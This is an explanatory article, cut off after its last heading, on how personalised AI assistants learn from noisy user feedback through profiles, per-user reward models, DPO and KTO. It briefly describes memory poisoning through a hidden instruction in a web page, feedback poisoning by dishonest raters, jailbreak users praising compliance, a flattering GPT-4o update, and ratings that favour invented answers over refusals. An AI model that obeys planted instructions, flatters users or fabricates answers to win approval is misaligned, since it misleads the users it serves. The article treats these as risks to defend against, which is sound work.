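# Learning safely from noisy, inconsistent and hostile user feedback in personalised generative AI

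## How personalised systems learn from feedback and how feedback goes wrong

A personalised generative AI system adapts what it writes to the person using it. Most such systems are assistants built on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, define a personalised language model as one that fits an individual's preferences, values or contextual knowledge by learning from that person's feedback on its output. These preferences include simple things such as the length, formality and technicality of an answer. No large public assistant worked this way when they wrote. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have since added persistent memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next (*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, 2026).

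Feedback here means anything a user does that the system treats as evidence of what the user wants. Some feedback is deliberate, such as a thumbs-up. Rephrasing a question also counts, because it suggests that the first answer was unsatisfactory.

A programmer might want only the one-line fix while she is debugging, but every step when she is teaching herself statistics in the evening. One afternoon she gives a long answer a thumbs-down. It isn't obvious what a system should learn from that click, and the harm from learning the wrong thing depends on where the feedback is used.

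### Where feedback ends up

*Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts personalisation methods by where the adaptation takes place. Feedback can be sorted the same way, by whether it ends up in one user's profile, in a reward model or set of weights fitted to one user, or in the weights of a model that everyone uses.

A profile is what a system stores about one user across conversations, as text, structured entries or numbers. Software adds the relevant parts of the profile to the model's input along with the user's next question, so the model can use them without itself being changed. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's version developed. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved a note when the user gave it a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past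 chats and writes memories from them unprompted. In June 2026, it began to roll out a new system built on that process.

The change brought a new source of mistakes, because a user who dictates a note knows what is in it, whereas a process that infers notes has to guess. Dir.bg's *ChatGPT изгражда подробни психологически профили на потребителите си*, a Bulgarian press account of research on real users' stored memories, describes someone who asked ChatGPT for bands similar to Nirvana. ChatGPT stored the conclusion that this person likes Nirvana, though it marked the inference as weakly supported. Similarly, a complaint from the programmer about one long answer could become the entry "prefers short answers", which would also shorten her statistics lessons. Entries also become outdated. Exame's *ChatGPT, Gemini e Claude agora lembram de você* (2026) warns that an old preference can keep shaping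 recommendations after it stops making sense.

Bad feedback in a user's profile harms that user. The user has a fair chance of catching it, since OpenAI shows users a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and lets them correct it.

The second destination is less visible. A preference label is a record that a user preferred one answer to another, or liked or disliked a single answer. A reward model is a model trained on such labels to score how good an answer is, and developers can fit one to a single user. Training a whole reward model per person would take far more labels than most people give, so the usual economy is to share most of it. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, set out the common form:

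$$r_u(x,y) = \mathbf{w}_u^{\top}\boldsymbol{\phi}(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer. The list $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ holds one score per style, such as conciseness or formality, which the system computes the same way for every user. The list $\mathbf{w}_u$ holds user $u$'s weights on those styles, which are non-negative and sum to one. Suppose the styles are brevity and thoroughness, and a terse answer scores 2 and 0 on them while a detailed one scores 0 and 2. For a user with weights 0.8 and 0.2, the terse answer has a weighted total of 1.6 and the detailed one 0.4. If a few wrong labels shift her weights to 0.5 each, both totals become 1 and the model ranks the two answers equally.

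Developers can also fit part of the language model itself to one user. The standard tool is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction $sBA$ to add to it, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$ and $s$ sets the size of the correction. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes a method called OPPU that fits one such adapter per user and reuses it for all of that user's queries. The programmer's single adapter therefore has to serve both her debugging and her statistics, and it will treat the two alike unless it learns the difference from her few labels.

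A profile in the prompt is simpler than training, but *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a prompt has room only for a lossy summary of a long history, and that prompts steer surface behaviour better than they reshape reasoning. It suggests using prompts for the immediate context and training for stable long-term preferences. The typical mistake with this approach is to train on a passing mood as if it were a stable preference.

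The harm again falls mainly on one user, but she has no sentence that she can read and delete. Some of one person's mistakes can also reach other users in diluted form. In the design that Lee and colleagues describe, all users' labels train the shared scores $\boldsymbol{\phi}$. In one set-up in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026), each user's adapter starts from a common adapter trained across all the training users.

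The third destination is the shared model. Preference tuning changes a model's weights so that it gives preferred answers more often, and Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Hypnosis* that providers periodically do this with feedback from ordinary users as well as paid annotators. OpenAI may train on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out, and a thumbs rating lets it use the entire conversation even if the user has opted out (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). For its commercial products, Anthropic does not train on customers' data by default, but a thumbs rating lets it keep the related conversation for up to five years and possibly train on it, after removing the link to the user's ID (*Is my data used for model training?*). Memory and training are separate uses of a person's data, as Exame explains, so someone who switches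 memory off has not necessarily opted out of training.

When users share a model, bad feedback harms all of them, including people who have never rated anything. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users. Even accurate labels can cause harm when users' preferences differ. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one user prefers a formal answer and another prefers a casual one, so a single shared reward model scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither person.

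### Error, inconsistency and deception

Designers of recommender systems, which suggest films and products, dealt with bad feedback long before chatbots existed. *Robust Recommender System* (2023) divides it into natural noise, which comes from human error, uncertainty and ambiguous behaviour, and malicious attacks, such as creating fake users to promote or bury an item. For a system personalised to one person, natural noise includes two problems that need different treatment.

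One is random error, as when the programmer's thumb slips or she skims an answer and misjudges it. These errors aren't biased in any particular direction, so they tend to cancel out with enough labels.

Feedback can also be inconsistent, varying with context, mood or time even though each label is accurate when the user gives it. Suppose a user wants different answer lengths for debugging and studying. If the system just averages her labels, it will settle on a medium length that suits neither, and more labels will only make it more confident in that choice. The remedy is to find out what the variation depends on. Sometimes it depends on the date, because her preferences have really changed. This is called preference drift, and it makes old labels misleading even though they were accurate when she gave them.

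Deception differs from both because somebody intends the system to draw a false conclusion. In feedback poisoning, a user misleads the provider by giving ratings meant to change a model trained on those ratings, which harms other users. Hillel and colleagues define this attacker narrowly, as someone with an ordinary account who chooses the prompts and the ratings while the model writes the answers. In profile poisoning, which the security literature calls memory poisoning, an outsider harms an innocent user by getting false information about them into their profile. The programmer might ask her assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to save a "preference" she never expressed.

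Provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, provides much of the defence against outsiders. If the record shows that a claim came from a web page, there is good reason not to store it as the user's wish. Provenance helps very little against dishonest raters, because their ratings really do come from the accounts they appear to come from.

A thumbs-down on a long answer looks the same in the log whether the user clicked by mistake, was short of time that day, has come to prefer shorter answers, or was taking part in a campaign to manipulate the system. Learning from it therefore requires some model of how people come to give feedback.

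### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it for language models: each answer has a hidden reward, and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Writing $u$ for the value of an answer to the user, and adding a parameter $k$ for how consistently she chooses, gives

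$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(k(u_A - u_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The version in Rafailov and colleagues has no $k$, which is the same as setting $k = 1$.

Suppose that while the programmer is debugging, the terse answer is worth 1 more to her than the detailed one. She picks the terse answer 73% of the time with $k = 1$, 99% of the time with $k = 5$, and half the time with $k = 0$. The flip rate, the share of labels that contradict the true preference, is therefore 27% with $k = 1$ and under 1% with $k = 5$. The flip rate also depends on the gap in value between the two answers. If the gap shrinks to 0.2, a user with $k = 5$ picks the better answer only 73% of the time, so even a careful user produces many flipped labels when the answers are nearly equal in value.

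The probability depends only on the product of $k$ and the gap. A gap of 5 with $k = 1$ gives the same label probabilities as a gap of 1 with $k = 5$, so no number of labels on that pair can distinguish a strong preference expressed carelessly from a mild one expressed carefully.

The model handles random error well, since $k$ describes it, but inconsistent preferences lead it to wrong estimates. Suppose the programmer has $k = 5$ throughout, with a gap of 1 in favour of terse answers when debugging and a gap of 1 in favour of detailed ones when studying. If 70% of her labels come from debugging, she picks the terse answer in about 70% of all comparisons. A system that ignores context will estimate the product of $k$ and the gap as about 0.83, when the true value is 5 for debugging and −5 for studying. She almost always chooses according to her preference in each setting, but the system will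 infer a weak, unreliable preference for brevity and give her terse answers when she is studying too.

The formula does not naturally account for deception. Someone who always rates against their real opinion would have a negative $k$, which a system could detect and correct by reversing the labels. A more sensible attacker rates honestly on nearly every subject and lies on one, which a single $k$ per person will not reveal.

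### From labels to weights

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to train a model on labels, has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to score the chosen answers in the data higher than the rejected ones. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do both at once, direct preference optimization or DPO. For any reward $r$, the best model under the penalty has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this means that any model implies a reward, namely $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the model makes an answer than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the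 question. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_w - m_l)\big)\Big], \qquad m_i = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x)}$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the labelled pairs. The numbers $m_w$ and $m_l$ measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier training has made each answer. Each training step makes $y_w$ likelier and $y_l$ less likely.

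A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. For example, a model with only two possible answers might start out giving the detailed one three times as often as the terse one, while 60% of labels favour the terse one. The DPO optimum multiplies the starting odds of the terse answer by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the tuned model gives the terse answer 43% of the time, so the detailed answer is still more common even though only a minority of labels favour it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned model gives the terse answer 95% of the time, far above the 60% in the data. Which result is worse depends on how far one trusts the labels.

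DPO is also particularly vulnerable to flipped labels, because its update gives each pair a multiplier that grows with how strongly the model's current ranking disagrees with the label. This helps correct the model's mistakes but is harmful when the label itself is wrong. For example, if the model's implied reward is already 5 units higher for the better answer, a correct label gets a multiplier of about 0.007 and a flipped one gets about 0.993.

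*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable. It can therefore use a thumbs-down on one answer, whereas DPO needs pairs. The method draws on Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO measures how much likelier the model in training makes an answer than the starting model did, and compares that with a reference point, an estimate of how far the model has moved overall. The result passes through an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, and training pushes desirable answers up the curve and undesirable ones down. Separate weights let developers count dislikes more heavily than likes, or the reverse.

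Because the curve flattens, an answer far from the reference point on either side has almost no effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a benefit, since real feedback is very noisy and a "desirable" answer to which the model assigns a very low probability may be mislabelled. They concede that a correct label can also have little effect under KTO if the preference behind it is hard to learn. The programmer's evening preference, which is rare in the data and conflicts with the rest of it, might be one example.

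### The order of the work

Someone who builds or judges such a system meets these problems in roughly this order.

1. Read the signal. Decide what the thumbs-down is evidence of: the length of the answer, its content, or nothing much.
2. Estimate the preference from a handful of labels that may contradict each other, and keep track of how uncertain the estimate is.
3. Update the profile, or decline to, after asking whether the change will last and whether the user was really its source.
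4. Train the shared model, with a decision about whose labels may affect it and how strongly.
5. Test the result before release, on honest users and on people who are trying to break it.
6. Repair what went wrong anyway. In a profile this may mean deleting a line, while in a shared model it may mean going back to an earlier set of weights.

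## Reading ratings, edits and replies as evidence of satisfaction

Users rarely rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers using a coding assistant and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A system that learned from ratings alone would have almost no information about most of its users, so builders also look at edits, follow-up messages, silence and users' choices between answers.

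### Thumbs

A thumbs-down shows that the user disliked an answer, but not which part of it. Ratings also come from a small minority of users, who may differ from the rest. Nam and colleagues think ratings are scarce because developers don't want to interrupt their work, and annoyed users may be more willing to stop and leave a rating than satisfied ones.

Suppose that 80% of answers satisfy their users, and that people rate 0.2% of the satisfying answers and 2.2% of the others. The overall rating rate is then 0.6%, as at Google, but 73% of the ratings are thumbs-down. Someone looking only at the ratings would conclude that the assistant usually fails. If satisfied users rated more often than dissatisfied ones, the ratings would instead overstate satisfaction. We can't tell from the ratings alone which group rates more often.

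Ratings also measure the user's impression of an answer, which may be wrong. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with invented ones and least satisfied with refusals. A model tuned on such ratings would learn to invent an answer when it doesn't have one.

### Choosing between two answers

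A side-by-side choice, in which the user picks the better of two answers to the same question, can isolate the effect of a single change. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which 87 paid participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Under ordinary instructions about using memory, participants preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the answer without it 41.9% of the time, a comparison that a thumbs-up on the personalised answer could not have revealed.

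The same study measured how often people repeat their choices. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, since labels flip more often when two answers are close in value, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance.

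These figures allow a rough estimate of the flip rate. If each choice independently contradicts the person's true preference with probability $p$, two choices agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Setting this to 0.68 gives $p = 0.20$, so about one label in five would be wrong. The same calculation gives 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. It assumes that all pairs in a group are equally hard, that nobody's preference really changed in three days, and that every disagreement was a reversal, although some people may have moved to "about the same". The researchers also chose pairs whose answers differed substantially, so the flip rate on ordinary pairs may well be higher.

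People can be much more consistent when they judge something other than their own preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then did so again after a long delay. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

Preferences averaged over many people are also stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, reports a reliability of about 0.97 between preferences estimated from random halves of the annotations. Averaging cancels individual errors, but a system fitted to one user has only that user's labels to average.

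### Edits and silence

An edit shows what the user wanted instead. If the programmer deletes every comment from a generated function, the system gets a far more specific clue than a thumbs-down would give. In 2024, Gao and colleagues built a method that infers a user's hidden preferences from such edits.

The reason for an edit can be unclear. A user may have renamed a variable to follow a company rule that the assistant had no way of knowing, or changed her mind about what the function should do. The system also misses any edit she makes in another program. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 regular users of chatbots and found that people accept poor answers and fix them by hand, and that novices did not always know they could give feedback. An answer that looks untouched in the log may therefore have needed a lot of repair.

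Silence is even harder to interpret, because a user who stops replying may have got what she needed or given up. In the student conversations analysed in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), messages expressing frustration were among the strongest signs that a student would soon stop using ChatGPT. Nam and colleagues found a similar but weak link among developers. Those whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to return in the next four (a correlation of 0.15). If unhappy users leave, the remaining feedback comes increasingly from people who like the product. Nam and colleagues studied only people with more than ten requests, which would leave out anyone who gave up after a few tries.

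### Follow-up messages

Follow-up messages are plentiful, and they often explain what was wrong with the response. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sort them using categories from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024). The categories are praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error with a correction, and asking for something that was missing. A request to label the y-axis of a plot counts as negative because it implies that the first plot was incomplete.

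The wording of a reply can make an answer seem better or worse than it was. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* treats many of the students' thank-yous as a polite way to end the conversation, and some of their complaints had doubtful grounds. One student disputed an answer because a friend had scored 84 out of 100.

Tone is also an unreliable sign of satisfaction. Nam and colleagues used a language model to rate the sentiment of developers' messages and found about 7% negative and 1% positive. They suggest that users often have to complain to get a better answer but gain nothing from giving praise. Their first version often classified pasted error messages as anger, so they added a step to separate the developer's own words from the error log. The final labels matched human judgement 75% of the time.

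Precision is the share of a detector's flagged messages that really contain what it is looking for, and recall is the share of all such messages that it finds. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 107 ChatGPT dialogues in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. They scored each detector by its average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing scores 17.8%, GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and the best method about 33%.

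Giving GPT-5.1 the preceding answer as well as the user's message lowered its score to about 20%. Saito and colleagues think the model mistook changes of subject for dissatisfaction, as when a user followed an explanation of a search function with an unrelated line of code. The user's previous message helped more, at least for detectors that look for unusual messages. One such detector's score rose from 20% to 33% when it could compare the user's current message with the previous one. For example, someone who asked for an Instagram bio and then wrote only "SHORTER" was complaining, but the complaint is hard to recognise from that word alone.

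### How much feedback software finds

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. Of these, 75 came from LMSYS, which was collected on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The other 34 came from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Feedback appeared in 73 of 108 second messages and in 109 of 111 messages from the fifth onwards.

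Two of the researchers independently labelled about 54 of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 when they also separated praise from complaint, and 0.60 on the finer categories. People seem to agree much less on how well a conversation went. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, reports a kappa of 0.13 between human annotators on the quality of interactions.

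Liu and colleagues then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to find the feedback. Its recall was 69.2% on short extracts whose last message always contained feedback. On whole conversations, its recall was 35.9% and its precision was 61.1%.

With those two figures, if 500 of 1,000 messages contain feedback, the detector finds about 179 of them and misses 321. It also wrongly flags about 114 others.

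Even this is too optimistic, because the detector's precision falls when feedback is rarer. In the test behind these figures, about 67% of messages contained feedback, and the detector wrongly flagged 47% of the messages that had none. If that false-alarm rate stayed the same and only 500 messages contained feedback, more than half of the detector's flags would be wrong.

| Per 1,000 messages | Contain feedback | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
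|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall as reported | 500 | 294 | 114 | 321 |
| Recall and false-alarm rate as measured | 500 | 413 | 233 | 321 |
| The test itself | 672 | 394 | 153 | 431 |

In the test, a message picked at random was more likely to contain feedback (67%) than one the detector had flagged (61%). These figures are somewhat uncertain because Liu and colleagues also report higher accuracy at separating praise, complaint and neither (55.4%) than at the easier task of separating feedback from no feedback (41.6%). Merging praise and complaint into one category can't lower accuracy, so they must have scored the two tasks differently. A newer model would probably do better, though the GPT-5.1 results from Saito and colleagues suggest that hidden dissatisfaction is still hard to detect.

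### Praise for unsafe answers and complaints about refusals

Feedback can be a bad guide even when the software classifies it correctly. Liu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity score to compare prompts that led to praise, prompts that led to complaints and random prompts. They took 1,000 prompts of each kind from each collection. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for complying with improper requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or persuade it to break its safety rules.

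In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) noticed users complaining when a model had rightly refused a harmful request. They used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to classify 10,000 follow-up messages sampled from WildChat, and it labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues found feedback in most follow-ups from the same collection, but they counted rephrased requests as feedback, whereas Peng and colleagues required explicit criticism or approval.

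Peng and colleagues wanted to train a reward model on these conversations, so they built a pipeline to clean up the feedback:

1. gpt-oss-120b places each follow-up on a five-level scale from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, with neutral as the default when the evidence is weak.
2. A neutral message counts as positive if it closely resembles a message containing praise within two turns of it. This added about 12,310 positive examples.
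3. For each complaint, gpt-oss-120b checks whether the model had refused and whether the request was harmful. If both are true, the complaint is unjustified. This corrected about 572 labels.
4. The pipeline discards the remaining neutral messages, which leaves about 186,000 examples.

In the first step, the prompt lets gpt-oss-120b grade the answer when a message is unclear, so some of the "user feedback" is actually the classifier's opinion.

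The refusal check used few labels but had a large effect. One test measured how often the reward model scored the better of two answers higher. On sensitive requests where the right answer was a refusal, the check raised accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4%. On harmless requests where the model should have helped, it lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%. The check seems to have replaced a strong bias towards compliance with a milder bias towards refusal. A builder who tested only the sensitive requests would have missed the drop in accuracy on harmless ones.

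Peng and colleagues also found that, with the same amount of data, reward models trained on feedback from ten times as many users were consistently better, which is a reason to limit the share of data from a few heavy users. When they used their reward model to guide the DPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the Llama model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, so noisy conversations can still be useful after filtering.

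### Whether the content of a complaint helps

"Make it shorter" is more informative than a thumbs-down, and one would expect a model to learn more from it. Liu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini replace answers that had drawn complaints. In one version it saw the complaint, and in the other it answered the original question afresh. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of these answers at a time. For comparison, they trained the same models with KTO on the sign of the feedback alone. The results with WildChat data were as follows (higher is better):

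| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO, sign only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Fresh answers, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers after complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, but worse results than fresh answers on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder. With LMSYS data, the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores and helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions are already explicit about what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow the instructions less closely. Much of Mistral's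 improvement came from copying a stronger model, since it improved greatly even when trained on random conversations.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), who had devised the feedback categories, dispute that such feedback is too noisy to use. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they asked two models to improve faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. They attribute the earlier results to automatic judges. When only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, a judge model chose that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

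Their evidence has a weakness too, because a language model also judged whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed poorly with human ones (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) on answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, where the error was known. On those answers, the smaller model still did better with the complaint, fixing 78% of the errors rather than 43%. It seems safe to conclude that a complaint helps to repair the answer it refers to. The results of Liu and colleagues are still mixed on whether training on complaints improves answers to other people's questions.

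### Choices for the builder

The builder should therefore use the content of a complaint to fix the current answer, but be slower to learn anything lasting from it. Some complaints are very specific, such as an example in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), where a user had rerun the build with a new checkpoint and reported that it was still broken. A message that says only "wrong" conveys little except that the feedback is negative, and one such message shouldn't change much.

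Before storing a complaint or training on it, the builder has to decide whom it applies to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge each complaint, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should affect the answer for everyone who asks the same question. The rest were matters of taste or circumstance, such as a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. *WildFeedback* (2024) has a separate category for complaints about style, such as wanting bullet points or a more casual tone. Peng and colleagues treated complaints that reflected personal preference as noise and removed them from one of their test sets. That makes sense for a shared model, but a personalised system needs those complaints.

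Builders should check that a response was safe before counting praise for it as a positive label. If the model complied with a harmful request, they should discard the praise, even if it was sincere. They should apply the same check to complaints about refusals, then test the reward model on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

When a wrong guess would be costly, the system can ask. If its reading of the feedback is right with probability $p$, a mistake costs $C$ and a question costs the user $c$ in time and annoyance, then asking is worthwhile when

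$$(1-p)\,C > c$$

This assumes that the user's reply resolves the uncertainty. With $p = 0.61$, asking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would be more than about two and a half times as bad as asking the question. Language models don't reliably ask unprompted. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reports that when a new message conflicts with an earlier request, they tend to just follow the new one.

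How a chatbot asks for feedback also matters. Sharma and colleagues built a chatbot with six features to help users give feedback, and had 20 people use both it and ordinary ChatGPT. People gave more feedback with these features, and its quality was higher.

If the programmer gives a long answer a thumbs-down, the assistant can shorten the next one without asking, because a wrong guess would waste only a few seconds of her time. A preference saved in her profile would last much longer, so the assistant should first ask whether she wants short answers all the time or only when she is debugging.

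## Estimating one person's preferences from few and contradictory answers

A wrong label does more damage when a system is learning about one person than about a crowd. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong. If a developer collects 101 labels on a question where everyone has the same true preference, the majority will be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. With five labels from one user, the majority will be wrong 16% of the time.

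A system may realistically have only about five conversations from which to learn a person's preferences. Lee and colleagues note that users in PRISM, a public dataset in which people chat with language models and score the answers, average only 5.7 conversations each. Other people's labels can't simply make up the shortfall, because those people may want something different.

### What five answers can show

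Suppose the programmer has compared five pairs of answers and picked the terse one four times and the detailed one once. Assume for now that she has a single preference, that terse and detailed are equally likely before she answers, and that each label is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. By Bayes' rule, each label for terse multiplies the odds that she prefers terse answers by $(1-p)/p$, and each label for detailed divides them by the same amount. The odds after five labels are therefore

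$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{4-1}$$

The odds are 12.7 to 1 (a probability of 93%) with a flip rate of 30%, and 729 to 1 (99.9%) with a flip rate of 10%.

Both calculations favour terse answers, but the chance of being wrong is 7% in one and 0.1% in the other. If the true flip rate is 30% and the system assumes 10%, it will be wrong after a result like this one about fifty times as often as it calculates. It will also save preferences too early. If the system saves a preference once its probability reaches 99%, terse must lead by three labels at an assumed flip rate of 10%, but by six at 30%.

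The five labels provide almost no evidence about which flip rate is right, because a four-to-one split is only 1.2 times as likely at 30% as at 10%. A system that starts by treating the two rates as equally likely should put the probability that she prefers terse answers at 96%. Using the 20% flip rate estimated earlier from repeated choices would give 98.5%. Better evidence about noise has to come from elsewhere, such as asking people the same question twice or estimating how reliable raters are across many users.

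### Inferring a user from a handful of comparisons

Real preferences have more than two possible values, so per-user reward models estimate a set of weights on several styles. Most such models produce a single best guess and treat it as equally reliable for everyone. Lee and colleagues designed variational reward factorization (VRF) to keep track of uncertainty as well. It works as follows:

1. A small language model processes each comparison the user has made and turns the chosen and rejected answers into lists of numbers. A further network converts these into a guess about where the user belongs in a space of possible preferences, with a margin of error for that guess.
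2. VRF combines the guesses into one estimate, giving more weight to those with smaller margins of error.
3. The same space contains 8 or 12 shared styles, which VRF learns from all users. Each has a centre and a spread. The closer the user's estimate is to a style, in both position and spread, the more weight that style gets.
4. To compare two new answers, VRF works out how much better one is than the other on each style. It then takes the average of these differences and their variance, using the user's weights.

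If guess $i$ has position $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, step 2 gives, for each coordinate,

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}, \qquad s_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}$$

If step 4 gives an average difference $d$ and a variance $v$, the predicted chance that the user prefers the first answer is

$$\sigma\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

The earlier user has weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on thoroughness. The terse answer is 2 points better on brevity and 2 points worse on thoroughness, so $d = 1.2$ and $v = 2.56$. The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula gives a 77% chance that she picks the terse answer, and VRF gives 70%. If all her weight were on brevity, the variance would be zero and the two formulas would agree. VRF uses the same formula in training, where a high variance reduces how much a comparison can change the model.

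Contradictory answers affect this calculation indirectly. The formula for $s_u$ contains only the margins of error, so two comparisons that point in opposite directions shrink it as much as two that agree. But the contradiction moves the user's position to somewhere between the styles, which spreads her weights and raises $v$. This lowers VRF's confidence, but VRF can't distinguish a user known to have mixed tastes from one whose tastes are unclear, because equal weights produce equal variance. The user's own spread $s_u$ affects the weights only through the matching in step 3, and if all the styles had the same spread, $s_u$ would cancel out.

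Lee and colleagues tested VRF on held-out comparisons. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each method scored the user's preferred answer higher. PAL and LoRe are earlier per-user methods.

| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated users) | TL;DR (annotators of summaries) | PRISM (chat users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
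| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

VRF did best on all three, but with real people it beat the shared model by only about two points. The simulated users were much easier to learn about. Each had fixed weights, and the pairs it labelled contained the best and worst of eight answers according to those weights.

A poorly personalised model can predict a user's preferences less accurately than a model shared by all users. PAL and LoRe both did worse than the shared model on the simulated users. Another method, PReF, was 94.4% accurate on simulated users with 45 comparisons each. On new users with nine comparisons each, it was 81.1% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the shared model.

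VRF's probabilities were also better calibrated than the shared model's in most settings. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On PRISM, it was 0.027 for VRF and 0.084 for the shared model, but on one version of TL;DR, VRF's error was slightly higher, at 0.122 compared with 0.116. Lee and colleagues compared VRF's calibration only with the shared model's, so their results don't show whether VRF is better calibrated than other per-user methods.

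The variance adjustment seems to matter more than the weighting of individual comparisons. Training with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy on PRISM from 61.8% to 58.2%, while replacing the weighted combination in step 2 with a plain average lowered it to 61.1%. These tests are good evidence that VRF copes with scarce labels, but none included deliberately flipped labels, so they don't measure how quickly VRF gets worse as the share of wrong labels grows.

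### Choosing which comparison to ask for

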